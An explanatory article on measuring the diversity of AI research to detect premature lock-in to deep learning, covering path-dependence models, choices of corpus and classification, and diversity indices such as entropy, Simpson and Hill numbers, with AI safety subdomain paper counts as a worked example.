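# Measuring research diversity in AI to detect premature lock-in to one paradigm

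## Lock-in, paradigms and the reasons to watch diversity

Research diversity is the spread of a field's effort over different ways of attacking its problems. Ecologists have numerical measures for the diversity of species in a habitat, and economists have similar ones for the concentration of firms in a market. Scholars of science policy have applied these measures to artificial intelligence (AI), where deep learning has come to dominate. Deep learning methods train large networks of simple computing units to find patterns in data. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) measured the diversity of a large collection of AI papers because they worried that the field might be settling on deep learning before anyone had properly tried the alternatives.

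An approach is a family of methods and assumptions for solving a problem. Deep learning is one approach. Another is symbolic reasoning, in which programmers write explicit facts and rules for a machine to manipulate. An approach becomes a paradigm when it is so dominant that it determines which problems researchers in the field work on, which tools they use and how they judge success. Lock-in occurs when the dominant approach has become hard to leave, even if an alternative is better. It is premature if it occurs before researchers have explored the alternatives enough to compare them.

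### How chance can pick a winner

The idea of lock-in comes from the economics of technology. It is part of the study of path dependence, in which outcomes depend on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. Railway gauge is a standard example. Puffert's *Path Dependence* recounts that George Stephenson laid early railways at 4 feet 8½ inches because he knew that width from coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured broader gauges, but over half of the world's routes still use Stephenson's because a new line is most useful when its gauge matches that of neighbouring lines.

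The best-known model of the process is that of the economist W. Brian Arthur. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined two technologies, A and B, and a long queue of adopters who each choose once and keep what they chose. Half of them (the R type) naturally prefer A and half (the S type) prefer B. Both technologies show increasing returns: the more people have already adopted one, the more it is worth to the next adopter, because experience improves it. Nobody knows the order of the queue. Puffert gives payoffs adapted from the later journal version, Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*:

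| Earlier adopters of the technology chosen | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R type chooses A, or S type chooses B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| R type chooses B, or S type chooses A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

At the start everyone follows taste, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads against tails. Taste is worth 2 points and every ten earlier adopters are worth 1, so a lead of more than 20 outweighs taste. For example, once A has 80 adopters and B has fewer than 60, even the S types do better with A. From then on everyone picks A and its lead only grows. With these numbers, the two technologies are equally likely to win, and the average wait for a winner is about 440 adoptions. The wait shrinks fast as returns grow stronger. If any lead of more than 10 outweighed taste, it would fall to about 120.

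The better technology may not win in such a market, and even someone with full knowledge of tastes and payoffs could not predict the winner. After lock-in, a small tax or subsidy no longer changes anyone's choice. None of this holds under diminishing returns, where a technology gets more expensive as more people adopt it (hydroelectric power, for example, runs out of good dam sites) and adopters move back to the less popular option. Arthur noted that even under increasing returns, both technologies can keep a share if the gains from experience level off.

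Nuclear power is the classic industrial case of lock-in. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traced their dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development by the US Navy, which wanted reactors for submarines. Light water therefore had a long head start when a civilian market opened, although Cowan reported a judgement that it was inferior to other designs. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International similarly reports that gas-cooled reactors seemed poised to dominate the first years of civilian nuclear power, and that factors outside the technology largely drove the choice of light water.

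### Was the winner worse, and could anyone have known?

Economists have disputed how much such stories prove. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguished three situations that the term "path dependence" covers. History may fix an outcome that is as good as any other, one that people later regret but could not have known to avoid, or one that is worse than a feasible alternative that somebody knew or could have known about at the time. They counted only the third kind, an avoidable error, as a market failure, and they thought convincing examples very hard to find.

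Liebowitz and Margolis use another of Arthur's examples. Suppose A is worth 10 to its first adopter and rises by 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and rises by 3. Each newcomer takes A, although B would be worth more once it had over thirty adopters. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that people who knew these payoffs would coordinate on B, or B's owner would sell it below cost to the first users and recover the loss later. The error survives only if someone can tell that B is better and yet nobody manages to profit from knowing it.

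Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted that well-known winners were inferior. Economists had long cited the QWERTY keyboard as a bad standard that shut out the much faster Dvorak layout. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis traced this claim to dubious experiments and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. The reactor case can be doubted in the same way. Light water's rivals never received comparable development, so the claim that they were better relies partly on an estimate of what they would have become.

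The objection is somewhat weaker for research, though. Its remedy needs foresight, and Puffert replies that foresight is typically missing in the cases that interest path-dependence scholars. He credits the economic historian Paul David with the most relevant point here, which is that lock-in can happen too quickly, before anyone knows the payoffs of the different paths. In science, researchers find out what an approach is worth mainly by working on it. Similarly, in a later model of Cowan's, which Liebowitz and Margolis summarise, each trial of a technology both improves it and reduces uncertainty about its merits. An approach that nobody works on therefore stays undeveloped, and its merits stay uncertain. It also tends to lack an owner who could pay people to try it, since most research ideas are free for anyone to use.

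### From technologies to paradigms

The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn held that scientists spend most of their time extending the scope and precision of the paradigm they already have. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, described similar habits in machine learning. Researchers commit to one type of model, and when it fails, they adjust its settings or blame a shortage of data or computing power before they consider a different type. As more people commit, the field acquires the software and hardware that type of model needs, which is the kind of increasing returns Arthur described. Facebook and Google developed software packages, PyTorch and TensorFlow, that made deep-learning models much easier to build, and chip makers designed hardware for the same calculations.

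Dotan and Milli also described how the rise of deep learning changed the way people compared approaches to machine learning. Arthur's model leaves this effect out because its payoffs follow a fixed schedule. Their example is ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs that drew on a database of over 14 million images. A deep network's success there in 2012 drew researchers to deep learning and to tests with abundant data and computing power, the conditions in which deep learning does best. A rival that worked well on small data sets would have ranked lower on these tests without getting any worse. So the evidence that a paradigm has beaten its competitors may come partly from tests that became standard because of that paradigm.

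For decades, only a minority of AI researchers worked on neural networks, the systems that deep learning trains. Researchers in the 1950s mostly wrote symbolic programs, and those in the 1980s built expert systems, which encode the rules of thumb of human specialists. Many of the key ideas behind deep learning also date from the 1950s and 1980s. According to Klinger and colleagues, these ideas could not work at scale until the 2010s, when large data sets had become available and graphics chips developed for video games turned out to suit the calculations.

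The paradigm that now prompts worries about lock-in was thus once the neglected alternative. This is a weak reason for patience with minority programmes, since people remember the case because the programme won, and nobody keeps a comparable list of programmes that deserved their neglect. The episode also suggests that lock-in is not inevitable, since AI researchers have already left one dominant approach for another.

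### Why keep alternatives alive, and why not

Klinger and colleagues give three reasons for preserving diversity, one of which is resilience. If a dominant design turns out to have a serious defect, researchers can switch to an alternative that is still being developed. Stirling argues in *On the Economics and Analysis of Diversity* that diversifying is useful even under ignorance, when nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. The argument applies naturally to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. In a report by AAAI (2025), an international society of AI researchers, a panel called current methods for aligning AI systems with human wishes extremely brittle and said there was a serious question whether any of them is the right way to proceed.

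Another reason is that different users need different things. Advertising and media have plenty of data, education has much less, and in medicine an opaque system may be unacceptable however accurate it is. The last reason is that new methods often combine old ones. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with tree search, a much older technique for looking ahead through possible moves.

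These reasons do not all call for the same amount of diversity. Recombination may require only a few people who still understand the older idea. Resilience requires more, because an alternative must be mature enough to take over within a reasonable time. No single laboratory or company captures the whole benefit of keeping an alternative going, so each has an incentive to leave the work to others.

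Convergence also has advantages. Arthur illustrated increasing returns with an island where drivers may use either side of the road, and nobody there would want the mixture to last. Researchers who share an approach share its software, chips and training courses. Newcomers can start from the best existing system, and common tests make results from different laboratories comparable. Progress speeds up because each improvement is useful to everyone. These gains come from the same increasing returns that can lead to lock-in, so a field cannot simply have the benefits without the risk. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, acknowledges that deliberate diversification means backing options that one currently rates lower and giving up some standardisation and economies of scale. Narrowing is sensible if one approach really is better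 for most purposes.

### Variety, balance and disparity

Judging whether a field has narrowed requires a definition of diversity. Stirling found the same three properties in the diversity measures of many disciplines. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are. Diversity increases when any one of these increases and the other two stay the same.

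A street with ten pizzerias, one curry restaurant and one noodle restaurant has a variety of three but poor balance. With four pizzerias, four pasta bars and four trattorias, the balance would be perfect, but visitors would have less choice than the variety and balance suggest, because the three types are similar and disparity is therefore low. A street with four Italian, four Indian and four Japanese restaurants would score well on all three properties.

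Variety is also hard to measure because it depends on how the categories are chosen. Someone who files all twelve pasta bars under one heading gets a variety of one, and someone who files them by dish gets three. Choosing the categories therefore involves judgements about disparity before any counting starts. In Stirling's own example, a community of twenty beetle species is less diverse than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. In AI, a count that treats several designs of neural network as separate categories could show high variety and good balance in a field where everyone does deep learning.

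### Three claims that need different evidence

Klinger and colleagues describe the worry about AI as a sequence in which a powerful but flawed design gains momentum, the diversity of ideas falls and creates a risk of lock-in, and regret follows when the design's full drawbacks become clear. They studied the momentum and the diversity, but not the regret. In public, people often argue as if the narrowing of AI research implied that the field had locked itself in too early, which it does not.

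Narrowing is a fall in measured diversity, whether good or bad. A diversity index can establish it directly by comparing the same kind of records, sorted into the same categories, over time. The drop must be too large to be a by-product of how people collected or labelled the records.

Evidence of lock-in has to show that leaving the current paradigm is hard. According to Puffert, David thought lock-in arises from parts that must fit one another, increasing returns to a common technique, and investments that are hard to reverse. In AI, the evidence would include specialised chips, software, skills and tests that a rival approach could not use. Stronger evidence would be that researchers stayed with the dominant approach even when a promising rival received moderate extra support, because this is how a locked-in market behaves in Arthur's model.

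Low diversity is a poor substitute for such evidence, as Arthur's model shows. If the first five adopters all happen to be R types, A has the whole market but nothing is locked in. Lock-in can also occur when A has 80 adopters and B has 59, which gives A only about 58 per cent of the market. At that point, a diversity index calculated on all adoptions to date would still indicate a well-balanced market, and one calculated on new adoptions alone would fall sharply only after the outcome was settled. Real researchers, unlike Arthur's adopters, can change their minds, but the example is still a reason not to rely on a diversity index for early warning of lock-in.

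To show that a field locked in prematurely, one needs to know how much work the alternatives had received when the commitment became hard to reverse, how they performed on tests that did not favour the winner, and what people could reasonably have known at the time. One does not need to prove that an alternative was better, so prematurity is easier to establish than the avoidable error that Liebowitz and Margolis demanded. Anyone who wants to act on the finding must still answer their question of whether a feasible remedy would be worth its cost.

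Shares can mislead here too, because exploration depends on the amount of work done and an index records only proportions. An approach with a 2 per cent share of a field that publishes 50,000 papers a year accounts for 1,000 papers, four times as many as an approach with half of a field that publishes 500.

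## Choosing what to count and sorting it into approaches

Measuring research diversity in AI requires choosing what to count, such as papers, grants, people or computing power, and then sorting it into approaches. An approach that accounts for most of one may account for much less of another. Both decisions come before any formula, and either can hide a convergence or create the appearance of one.

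### Papers, citations, grants and careers

Papers are the usual starting point because they are plentiful, dated and mostly easy to obtain. Klinger and colleagues downloaded all 1.84 million articles posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website for preprints (papers that need not have been peer reviewed), and picked out those on AI. Preprints appear quickly and include eccentric ideas that referees might reject, which is useful to anyone looking for neglected approaches. Companies also use the site to announce results ahead of conferences and product launches. But 94 per cent of the AI papers that Klinger and colleagues found appeared after 2012, so arXiv provides little evidence of how researchers divided their effort before deep learning took off.

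The group of people who post preprints also changes. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Behind the Paper Explosion* that nearly all the growth in computer science papers between 2010 and 2025 came from a growing number of authors. When they split the credit for each paper equally among its authors, average output per person hardly changed, so a count of papers roughly tracks the number of active researchers. However, most authors new to arXiv's computer science section had already published elsewhere. If logicians took up preprints later than machine-learning researchers did, measured diversity would rise as the logicians arrived, even though nobody had changed approach.

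Conference papers have passed peer review, but the choice of conferences partly determines the result. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covered ten leading conferences, two for each of five areas: general AI, computer vision, machine learning, language processing and web search. That list is reasonable for a study of funding, but in a study of diversity, the absence of a robotics conference would make robotics look marginal. Accepted papers also reflect the preferences of referees, not just those of researchers. Li and colleagues avoided this problem for one major machine-learning conference, ICLR, by counting every submission. Comparing submissions with acceptances could show whether researchers had stopped trying alternatives or referees had stopped accepting them.

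Citations measure how much other researchers use a piece of work. They take years to accumulate, and an approach with few followers gets few citations partly because there are few people to cite it. Weighting papers by citations would therefore tend to exaggerate the dominant approach's lead. It would also give companies more influence over the result, since papers funded by large technology firms are cited more on average.

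Grant records include projects that failed and never led to a paper. But a grant describes what researchers planned to do, and grant databases leave out the research that companies pay for themselves. Acknowledgements in papers reveal some of that company funding, but many papers name no funder. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* counted 45,893 funded papers among 114,090 in AI, about 40 per cent.

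Career records can also show who would still be able to revive an approach. A researcher who trained in symbolic methods and now works on deep learning could help revive symbolic methods, even if their recent papers show no sign of that training. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a survey of the literature, summarises a study by Jurowetzki and colleagues that followed 143,000 AI researchers from 2000 to 2021. Moves from universities to companies became more common, and the researchers who moved then produced less novel and less cited work. But the study used a database of publications, so it would lose track of anyone who joined a company and stopped publishing. That is a large gap if 70 per cent of new doctoral graduates now go straight into industry, as *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reports from earlier research.

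### What companies keep back

Klinger and colleagues knew that companies would not disclose all their research, but expected the missing part to be mostly applied work. More recent reports suggest that companies also hold back work on their most advanced models. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, researchers from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, told the Financial Times in 2025 that managers had delayed some papers by up to six months and blocked others, including papers with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the laboratory held back work that showed its own models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in models from its competitor OpenAI.

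Leading laboratories in general are disclosing less, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. Stanford University (2025) noted that Meta released no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4 and that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came late. Outside evaluations may not fill the gap. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what independent evaluators could publish about their models.

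Secrecy of this kind can make a field look more diverse than it is. Suppose that researchers write 1,000 papers a year, 800 of them on deep learning. If companies start to withhold 300 of the deep-learning papers, deep learning's share of published papers falls from 80 to 71 per cent, although nobody has changed what they work on. If companies mainly withheld work on alternatives instead, the field would look less diverse than it is. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of work is being withheld, and because secrecy has increased, it can distort a trend as well as a single year's figure.

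A count of papers also ignores how much work went into each one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated that OpenAI trained its GPT-4.5 model on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 per chip per hour, even the low ends of both ranges imply a cost of about $130 million. A report on such a model still counts as one paper, the same as a report on a student project that ran on one chip over a weekend.

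Computing power is therefore an attractive alternative unit, but the available figures are not detailed enough. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the runs that produce released models took up only 9.6 per cent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The shares were 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings covered parts of 2024 and 2025. The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models.

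That remainder is where a company would test an alternative to its main approach, but the figures do not divide it by approach. Epoch AI could not separate OpenAI's "training" from its "research" because it is not known where the company draws the line. The estimates also describe a period of much lower spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The richest laboratories may explore less than their budgets would allow. Epoch AI suggests that they might stick to proven recipes because a failed gamble on a huge training run is so expensive, while poorer rivals have more reason to try risky ideas. This argument is plausible, but it is based on incentives rather than measurements.

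Counting computing power also favors approaches that use a lot of it. A logician may need only a laptop, so deep learning would dominate the total even if half of all researchers worked on something else. A fall in diversity is more convincing if it appears in counts of papers, people and computing power.

### From keywords to language models

After choosing a corpus, the set of records to count, the analyst needs to assign each record to a category. The simplest method is to search for keywords. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, extended a list of 186 terms from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development to 255, then collected the 4.9 million papers since 1990 that had at least one of the terms in the title or abstract. Anyone can inspect such a list and repeat the search. Their list also consists mostly of techniques, such as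 logistic regression and convolutional neural networks, so it is closer to a list of approaches than most subject headings are.

Keywords can be ambiguous. A "neural network" in neuroscience may consist of brain cells, and GPT in pharmacology is an enzyme that doctors measure to detect liver damage, so Méndez Isla and colleagues did not count the first term in neuroscience papers or the second in pharmacology papers. Abstracts that mention neural networks only to report that something else worked better are harder to deal with. A keyword list also finds only the approaches that its compilers could name. It may therefore miss promising alternatives that don't have a settled name yet, which are the most important for a study of premature lock-in to include.

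Any broad search also brings in papers that use AI without contributing to it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) sorted 1.1 million publications, of which 30.9 per cent used AI as a tool, 25.3 per cent adapted existing AI and 5.7 per cent did foundational work on it. About one in eleven of the AI-related papers was therefore foundational. If thousands of biologists adopted the same deep-learning package, a corpus that included their papers could become less diverse even if AI researchers were exploring as widely as before.

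Labels chosen by authors avoid some of these errors, since authors know what their papers are about. But authors choose labels to reach particular readers, and their habits change. Klinger and colleagues found that topics typical of the arXiv category "Neural and Evolutionary Computing" declined from the 2010s, just as neural methods became popular. Presumably much of the new work was labelled as machine learning, vision or language instead. Someone relying on that label would have concluded that neural networks were in decline.

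Topic models don't need labels or a list of terms. They group words that occur together into topics and describe each document as a mix of those topics. The most widely used topic model, Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), treats each document as if a random process had written it, which *A network approach to topic models* (Gerlach, Peixoto and Altmann, 2017) sets out step by step. The document first gets a mix of topics, perhaps 60 per cent medical imaging and 40 per cent neural networks. For each word, the process picks a topic at random in those proportions and then picks a word from that topic's vocabulary. In a real document only the words are known, so the algorithm estimates which mixes and vocabularies would best account for them.

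An analyst using LDA has to set the number of topics in advance, so that number doesn't show how varied the research is. LDA also assumes that the topic mixes follow a Dirichlet distribution. Gerlach and colleagues object that this implies a single typical mix for the whole corpus. That assumption would fit badly if, for example, theorists and engineers combined topics in quite different ways.

Their alternative, topSBM, adapts the stochastic block model, a method of finding communities in networks. Each document and each word is a point in the network, and each occurrence of a word in a document adds a link between them. The algorithm groups points with similar patterns of links. For instance, it might group "pixel" and "segmentation" because they occur in the same kinds of documents. Using more groups captures the links more exactly, but the groups then take longer to describe, so the algorithm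 chooses the grouping that gives the shortest combined description of groups and links. It also groups the groups, so broad topics contain narrower ones. *A Review of Stochastic Block Models and Extensions for Graph Clustering* (2019) notes that block models usually assign each item to a single group. topSBM still gives every document a mix of topics, because a document's words can come from several groups.

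In tests by Gerlach and colleagues, topSBM described texts better than LDA, even artificial texts generated by LDA's own model. Klinger and colleagues chose topSBM mainly because it makes weaker assumptions and finds the number of topics automatically. But describing word patterns better does not make the topics correspond to research approaches. Klinger and colleagues' model produced 750 topics, from which they removed 193 that occurred in more than 10 per cent of papers or consisted of only one or two words. Most of the common ones were filler, such as "recent previous variety". This rule could be risky in a study of lock-in. If the vocabulary of deep learning formed a single topic and spread to more than 10 per cent of papers, the rule would remove deep learning from the data because it had become common.

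Citation clustering groups papers that cite each other or the same works. It can reveal that papers belong to the same intellectual lineage even when they use different terms, since followers of an approach tend to cite its founders. But citations also follow subject matter, so papers that use rival methods to read X-rays may fall into one cluster because they cite the same medical studies. New papers are also hard to place by who cites them, because they have few citations yet.

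A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model calculates from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Méndez Isla and colleagues used 1,024 numbers for each paper. Embeddings handle synonyms well, and an algorithm can cluster papers with similar embeddings without a list of terms. However, which papers count as similar depends on the language model, and that similarity may reflect a paper's subject more than its method.

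An analyst can also give a language model written definitions and ask it to classify each paper. This is the most promising of these methods for sorting by approach, because the model can distinguish a technique that a paper proposes from one that it criticises. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) used such a classifier to separate theoretical papers from empirical ones, a distinction that no short list of keywords would capture. It labelled 10.3 per cent of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine-learning conference, as theoretical, while authors had described 9 per cent of submissions that way. The agreement is encouraging but weak as a test, because the figures cover different sets of papers and similar percentages don't show that individual papers were classified the same way.

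### How far apart two categories are

Measures that include disparity also need a distance between every pair of categories. Analysts usually calculate a similarity first and then subtract it from one. They often use cosine similarity. For yes-or-no data, this is the overlap between two categories divided by the square root of the product of their sizes. If topic A occurs in 100 papers, topic B in 400 and both together in 20, their similarity is 20 ÷ √(100 × 400) = 0.1, and their distance is 0.9.

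Klinger and colleagues used this kind of co-occurrence within articles. It is easy to calculate, but it measures which things researchers combine, not which are alike. "Neural networks" and "X-ray diagnosis" would be close because many papers contain both, although one is a method and the other is a use for it. Two nearly identical network designs might be far apart because a researcher who uses one doesn't need the other.

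The same formula works with citations. *Comparing different implementations of similarity for disparity measures in studies on interdisciplinarity* (Thijs, Huang and Glänzel) applied several versions of it to 24.4 million publications. Disciplines can count as similar if they cite the same works, if later papers cite them together, or if they cite each other. The table gives the average similarity between 74 disciplines.

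| Basis of similarity | 2008–2010 | 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Citing the same works | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| Cited together, within three years | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| Cited together, no time limit | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| Citing each other | 0.010 | 0.009 |

The disciplines became 37 per cent more similar in eight years by the first measure but barely changed by the last two. An analyst who recalculated distances every few years could therefore report a loss of disparity or no loss from the same literature, depending on the measure. Thijs and colleagues preferred the first measure because it was sensitive to structural change and still reasonably stable. They also advised against very fine categories. With 255 categories, only 14 to 22 per cent of pairs had any link, which left most distances undefined.

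The usual way to compare categories with embeddings is to average the embeddings of all papers in each category and measure the distance between the averages. This gives a distance for every pair of categories, but subject matter again affects the result. If papers on hand-written rules and papers on deep learning are both about reading X-rays, their averages may be close because they share a subject, and the distance would then understate how different the approaches are.

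### When topics and approaches part ways

All these difficulties are versions of a more basic one, which is that a field can study diverse subjects with uniform methods. Imagine a field with ten application topics, such as translation, weather forecasting and medical imaging, and 100 papers a year on each. At first, researchers on every topic divide their papers equally among five approaches: hand-written rules, search, statistical models, evolutionary algorithms and deep learning. Ten years later, everyone uses deep learning.

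| | At the start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers by topic | 100 on each of ten | 100 on each of ten |
| Papers by approach | 200 on each of five | 1,000 on one |

If an analyst sorts the papers by topic, variety and balance are the same in both years, so a diversity index based on those topics would not change even though four of the five approaches had disappeared.

Topics can also become less diverse while approaches become more so. Suppose the field starts with ten equally popular topics and uses deep learning for all of them. An epidemic breaks out, and every researcher turns to forecasting its spread. Nobody knows what will work, so they divide their 1,000 papers equally among the five approaches. The number of topics falls from ten to one, and an analyst who looked only at topics might warn of lock-in just as the field had begun to explore alternatives to deep learning.

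In practice, topic models usually mix the two kinds of category. Klinger and colleagues measured what they call "thematic diversity", and their topics included Gaussian processes, a statistical technique, alongside pandemics and education. New applications could keep an index of such topics steady while methods converged, and a fall in the index could mean less variety in either applications or methods. Recording each paper's subject and approach separately would distinguish these cases. In the first example, a table with ten rows for subjects and five columns for approaches would show the papers moving into one column. It would also show a partial shift, in which an old approach survives on one or two subjects where it still works best.

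### Sorting by approach

To fill in those columns, an analyst needs a definition of each approach that does not depend on what researchers use it for. The definition could be based on whether a system gets its knowledge from human experts or from data, and whether it stores that knowledge as explicit rules or as the strengths of connections in a network. The right level of detail depends on what the analyst is worried about. An analyst worried that deep learning as a whole has a serious defect would group all types of neural network together, while one worried that everyone has settled on the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, would need separate categories for other designs.

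The classifier should also record whether each paper proposes a method, uses it as a tool, or includes it only as a baseline. Abstracts often leave this unclear, so a reliable decision may require the full text. The classifier should divide credit for a hybrid method among the approaches it combines, much as Li and colleagues divided papers among the categories each paper's authors had listed. AlphaGo, for example, would count partly as deep learning and partly as tree search.

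A fixed scheme has no place for new approaches. A category for papers that fit none of the definitions would help, provided that someone regularly reads the papers in it. If a new approach turns up there, the analyst should add it to the scheme and sort the entire corpus again. Otherwise the approach would seem to have begun in the year someone noticed it.

Experts should label a sample of papers from every period by hand and compare their labels with the classifier's, paper by paper. A constant error rate would do limited harm to a measured trend, but a classifier that increasingly mistook unfamiliar methods for deep learning would do much more, because its errors would look like a decline in diversity.

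Ideally, distances between approaches would come from evidence about the methods themselves, such as which data, software and chips they need and what makes them fail. This would take more expert judgement than counting shared words or citations, but it would fit the reason for wanting alternatives, since a second approach offers little protection if it fails in the same situations as the first.

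## Calculating variety, balance and disparity

Once every record has a category, an analyst can calculate each category's share of the total. Most diversity measures combine these shares, and some also use the distances between categories. In the formulas below, pᵢ is the share of category i, N is the number of categories, and Σ means the sum over all categories of the expression that follows.

AI safety research provides real data for an example. Between 2019 and 2026, three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 2,328 papers that a language model classified as safety research and sorted into 17 subdomains. The largest are interpretability (studying what happens inside a trained model), with 657 papers, and alignment training (training models to behave as people intend), with 457. Adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to trick a model) has 298, red-teaming (attacking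 a model to find its weaknesses) has 286, safeguards have 199, and scalable oversight (supervising models whose work is hard for people to check) has 164. The other eleven subdomains have 55, 53, 45, 34, 27, 26, 9, 8, 5, 3 and 2.

### Category count, entropy and concentration

The simplest measure is the category count N, which is 17 here. It reflects variety but ignores balance and disparity. AI welfare, with 2 papers, adds as much to the count as interpretability, with 657. The count would stay at 17 even if nearly everyone moved to interpretability, as long as each of the other subdomains kept at least one paper.

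Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory, reflects both variety and balance:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Interpretability has a share of 0.282, whose base-2 logarithm is about −1.825, so it contributes 0.282 × 1.825 = 0.515. The 17 contributions add up to 3.0 bits. The ecologist Jost explains in *Entropy and diversity* (2006) that entropy in bits is the average number of yes/no questions an efficient questioner needs to identify the category of a random item. Entropy does not measure disparity, and entropies are comparable only if they use the same base, since the same papers score 2.08 with natural logarithms.

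The Simpson index is the sum of the squared shares:

λ = Σ pᵢ²

Simpson's index, λ, is the sum of the subdomains' squared shares of papers. It equals the probability that two papers drawn at random, with replacement, belong to the same subdomain. For the safety papers it is 0.164. Economists call the same sum the Herfindahl or Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and Stirling notes that US regulators use it to judge market share. A high value means low diversity, so many researchers report 1 − λ instead, which is 0.836 here. Squaring gives large subdomains much more influence. Interpretability accounts for almost half of λ, and the eleven smallest subdomains together account for about 1 per cent. Like entropy, the index ignores disparity.

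The Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income inequality, compares the shares of every pair of categories:

G = Σᵢⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ| ÷ 2N

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one of many categories has almost the entire total. The safety papers score 0.65. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, endorses an earlier argument that the coefficient is a perfect indicator of balance, but points out that it does not measure variety. A field with two equally popular approaches and a field with twenty both score 0. Stirling lists 1 − λ under the name "Gini", so readers need to check which formula a study used.

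Measuring balance without considering variety can give misleading results. Suppose research stopped in the eleven smallest safety subdomains. If the analyst deleted them from the list, the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.65 to 0.26, because the six remaining subdomains have fairly similar shares, and research would seem much better balanced. If the analyst kept them on the list with zero papers each, the coefficient would rise to 0.74. Anyone who uses the coefficient to track a field should therefore keep the same list of categories throughout.

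### Effective numbers

Bits and probabilities are hard to compare with each other or with a count. Jost converts each score into the number of equally common categories that would produce it. If there were D of them, each would have a share of 1/D, and λ would be D × (1/D)² = 1/D. The safety papers have a λ of 0.164, so they are as concentrated as a field with 1 ÷ 0.164, or about 6.1, equally common subdomains. For entropy, D equally common categories give log₂ D bits, so D is 2 to the power of H, or about 8.0 for these papers.

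Hill (1973), in *Diversity and Evenness*, showed that the category count and the two effective numbers above belong to a single family. The effective number of order q, also called the Hill number, is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The higher the order q, the less rare categories count. At order 0, every category with at least one paper adds 1 to the sum, so the result is the number of those categories. At order 2, the formula becomes 1/λ. The formula is undefined at order 1, where the exponent would require dividing by zero, but the result approaches 2 to the power of H as q approaches 1. Jost regards order 1 as the neutral choice, since lower orders favour rare categories disproportionately and higher orders favour common ones. As q grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share, or 3.5 for the safety papers.

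The table shows how the measures respond to three hypothetical changes. In the first, the eleven smallest subdomains disappear along with their papers. In the second, the analyst merges adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards. In the third, the field doubles, gaining 2,328 papers in 17 entirely new subdomains that are the same sizes as the existing ones.

| Measure | As counted | Eleven smallest disappear | Three merged | Duplicated |
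|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number, order 0 | 17 | 6 | 15 | 34 |
| Effective number, order 1 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 16.0 |
| Effective number, order 2 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 12.2 |
| Shannon entropy (bits) | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 − λ | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The eleven smallest subdomains contain 11 per cent of the papers. Losing them cuts the effective number by 65 per cent at order 0, by a third at order 1 and by a fifth at order 2. Someone looking only at order 2 might miss the loss of most of a field's minority programmes.

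The merger reduces the order-2 number from 6.1 to 4.2, a larger drop than the disappearance of eleven subdomains causes, although nobody has changed what they work on. Both classifications are reasonable, because adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards are separate specialities that all concern attacks on models and defences against them. An effective number of 6.1 is therefore only meaningful together with the list of categories used to calculate it.

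### Why effective numbers double

Most people would say that the duplicated field is twice as diverse as the original, and all its effective numbers do double. Duplication halves each category's share and adds a second category of the same size, so the sum Σ pᵢ^q becomes 2 × Σ (pᵢ/2)^q = 2^(1−q) × Σ pᵢ^q. Raising this to the power 1/(1−q) turns the factor 2^(1−q) into 2. At order 1, duplication adds one bit of entropy, so the effective number doubles from 2^H to 2^(H+1).

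Raw entropy rises only from 3.0 to 4.0 bits, because the questioner needs just one more question to find out whether the paper belongs to the old or new half of the field. 1 − λ has even less room to rise, since it can never exceed 1, and the Gini coefficient does not change.

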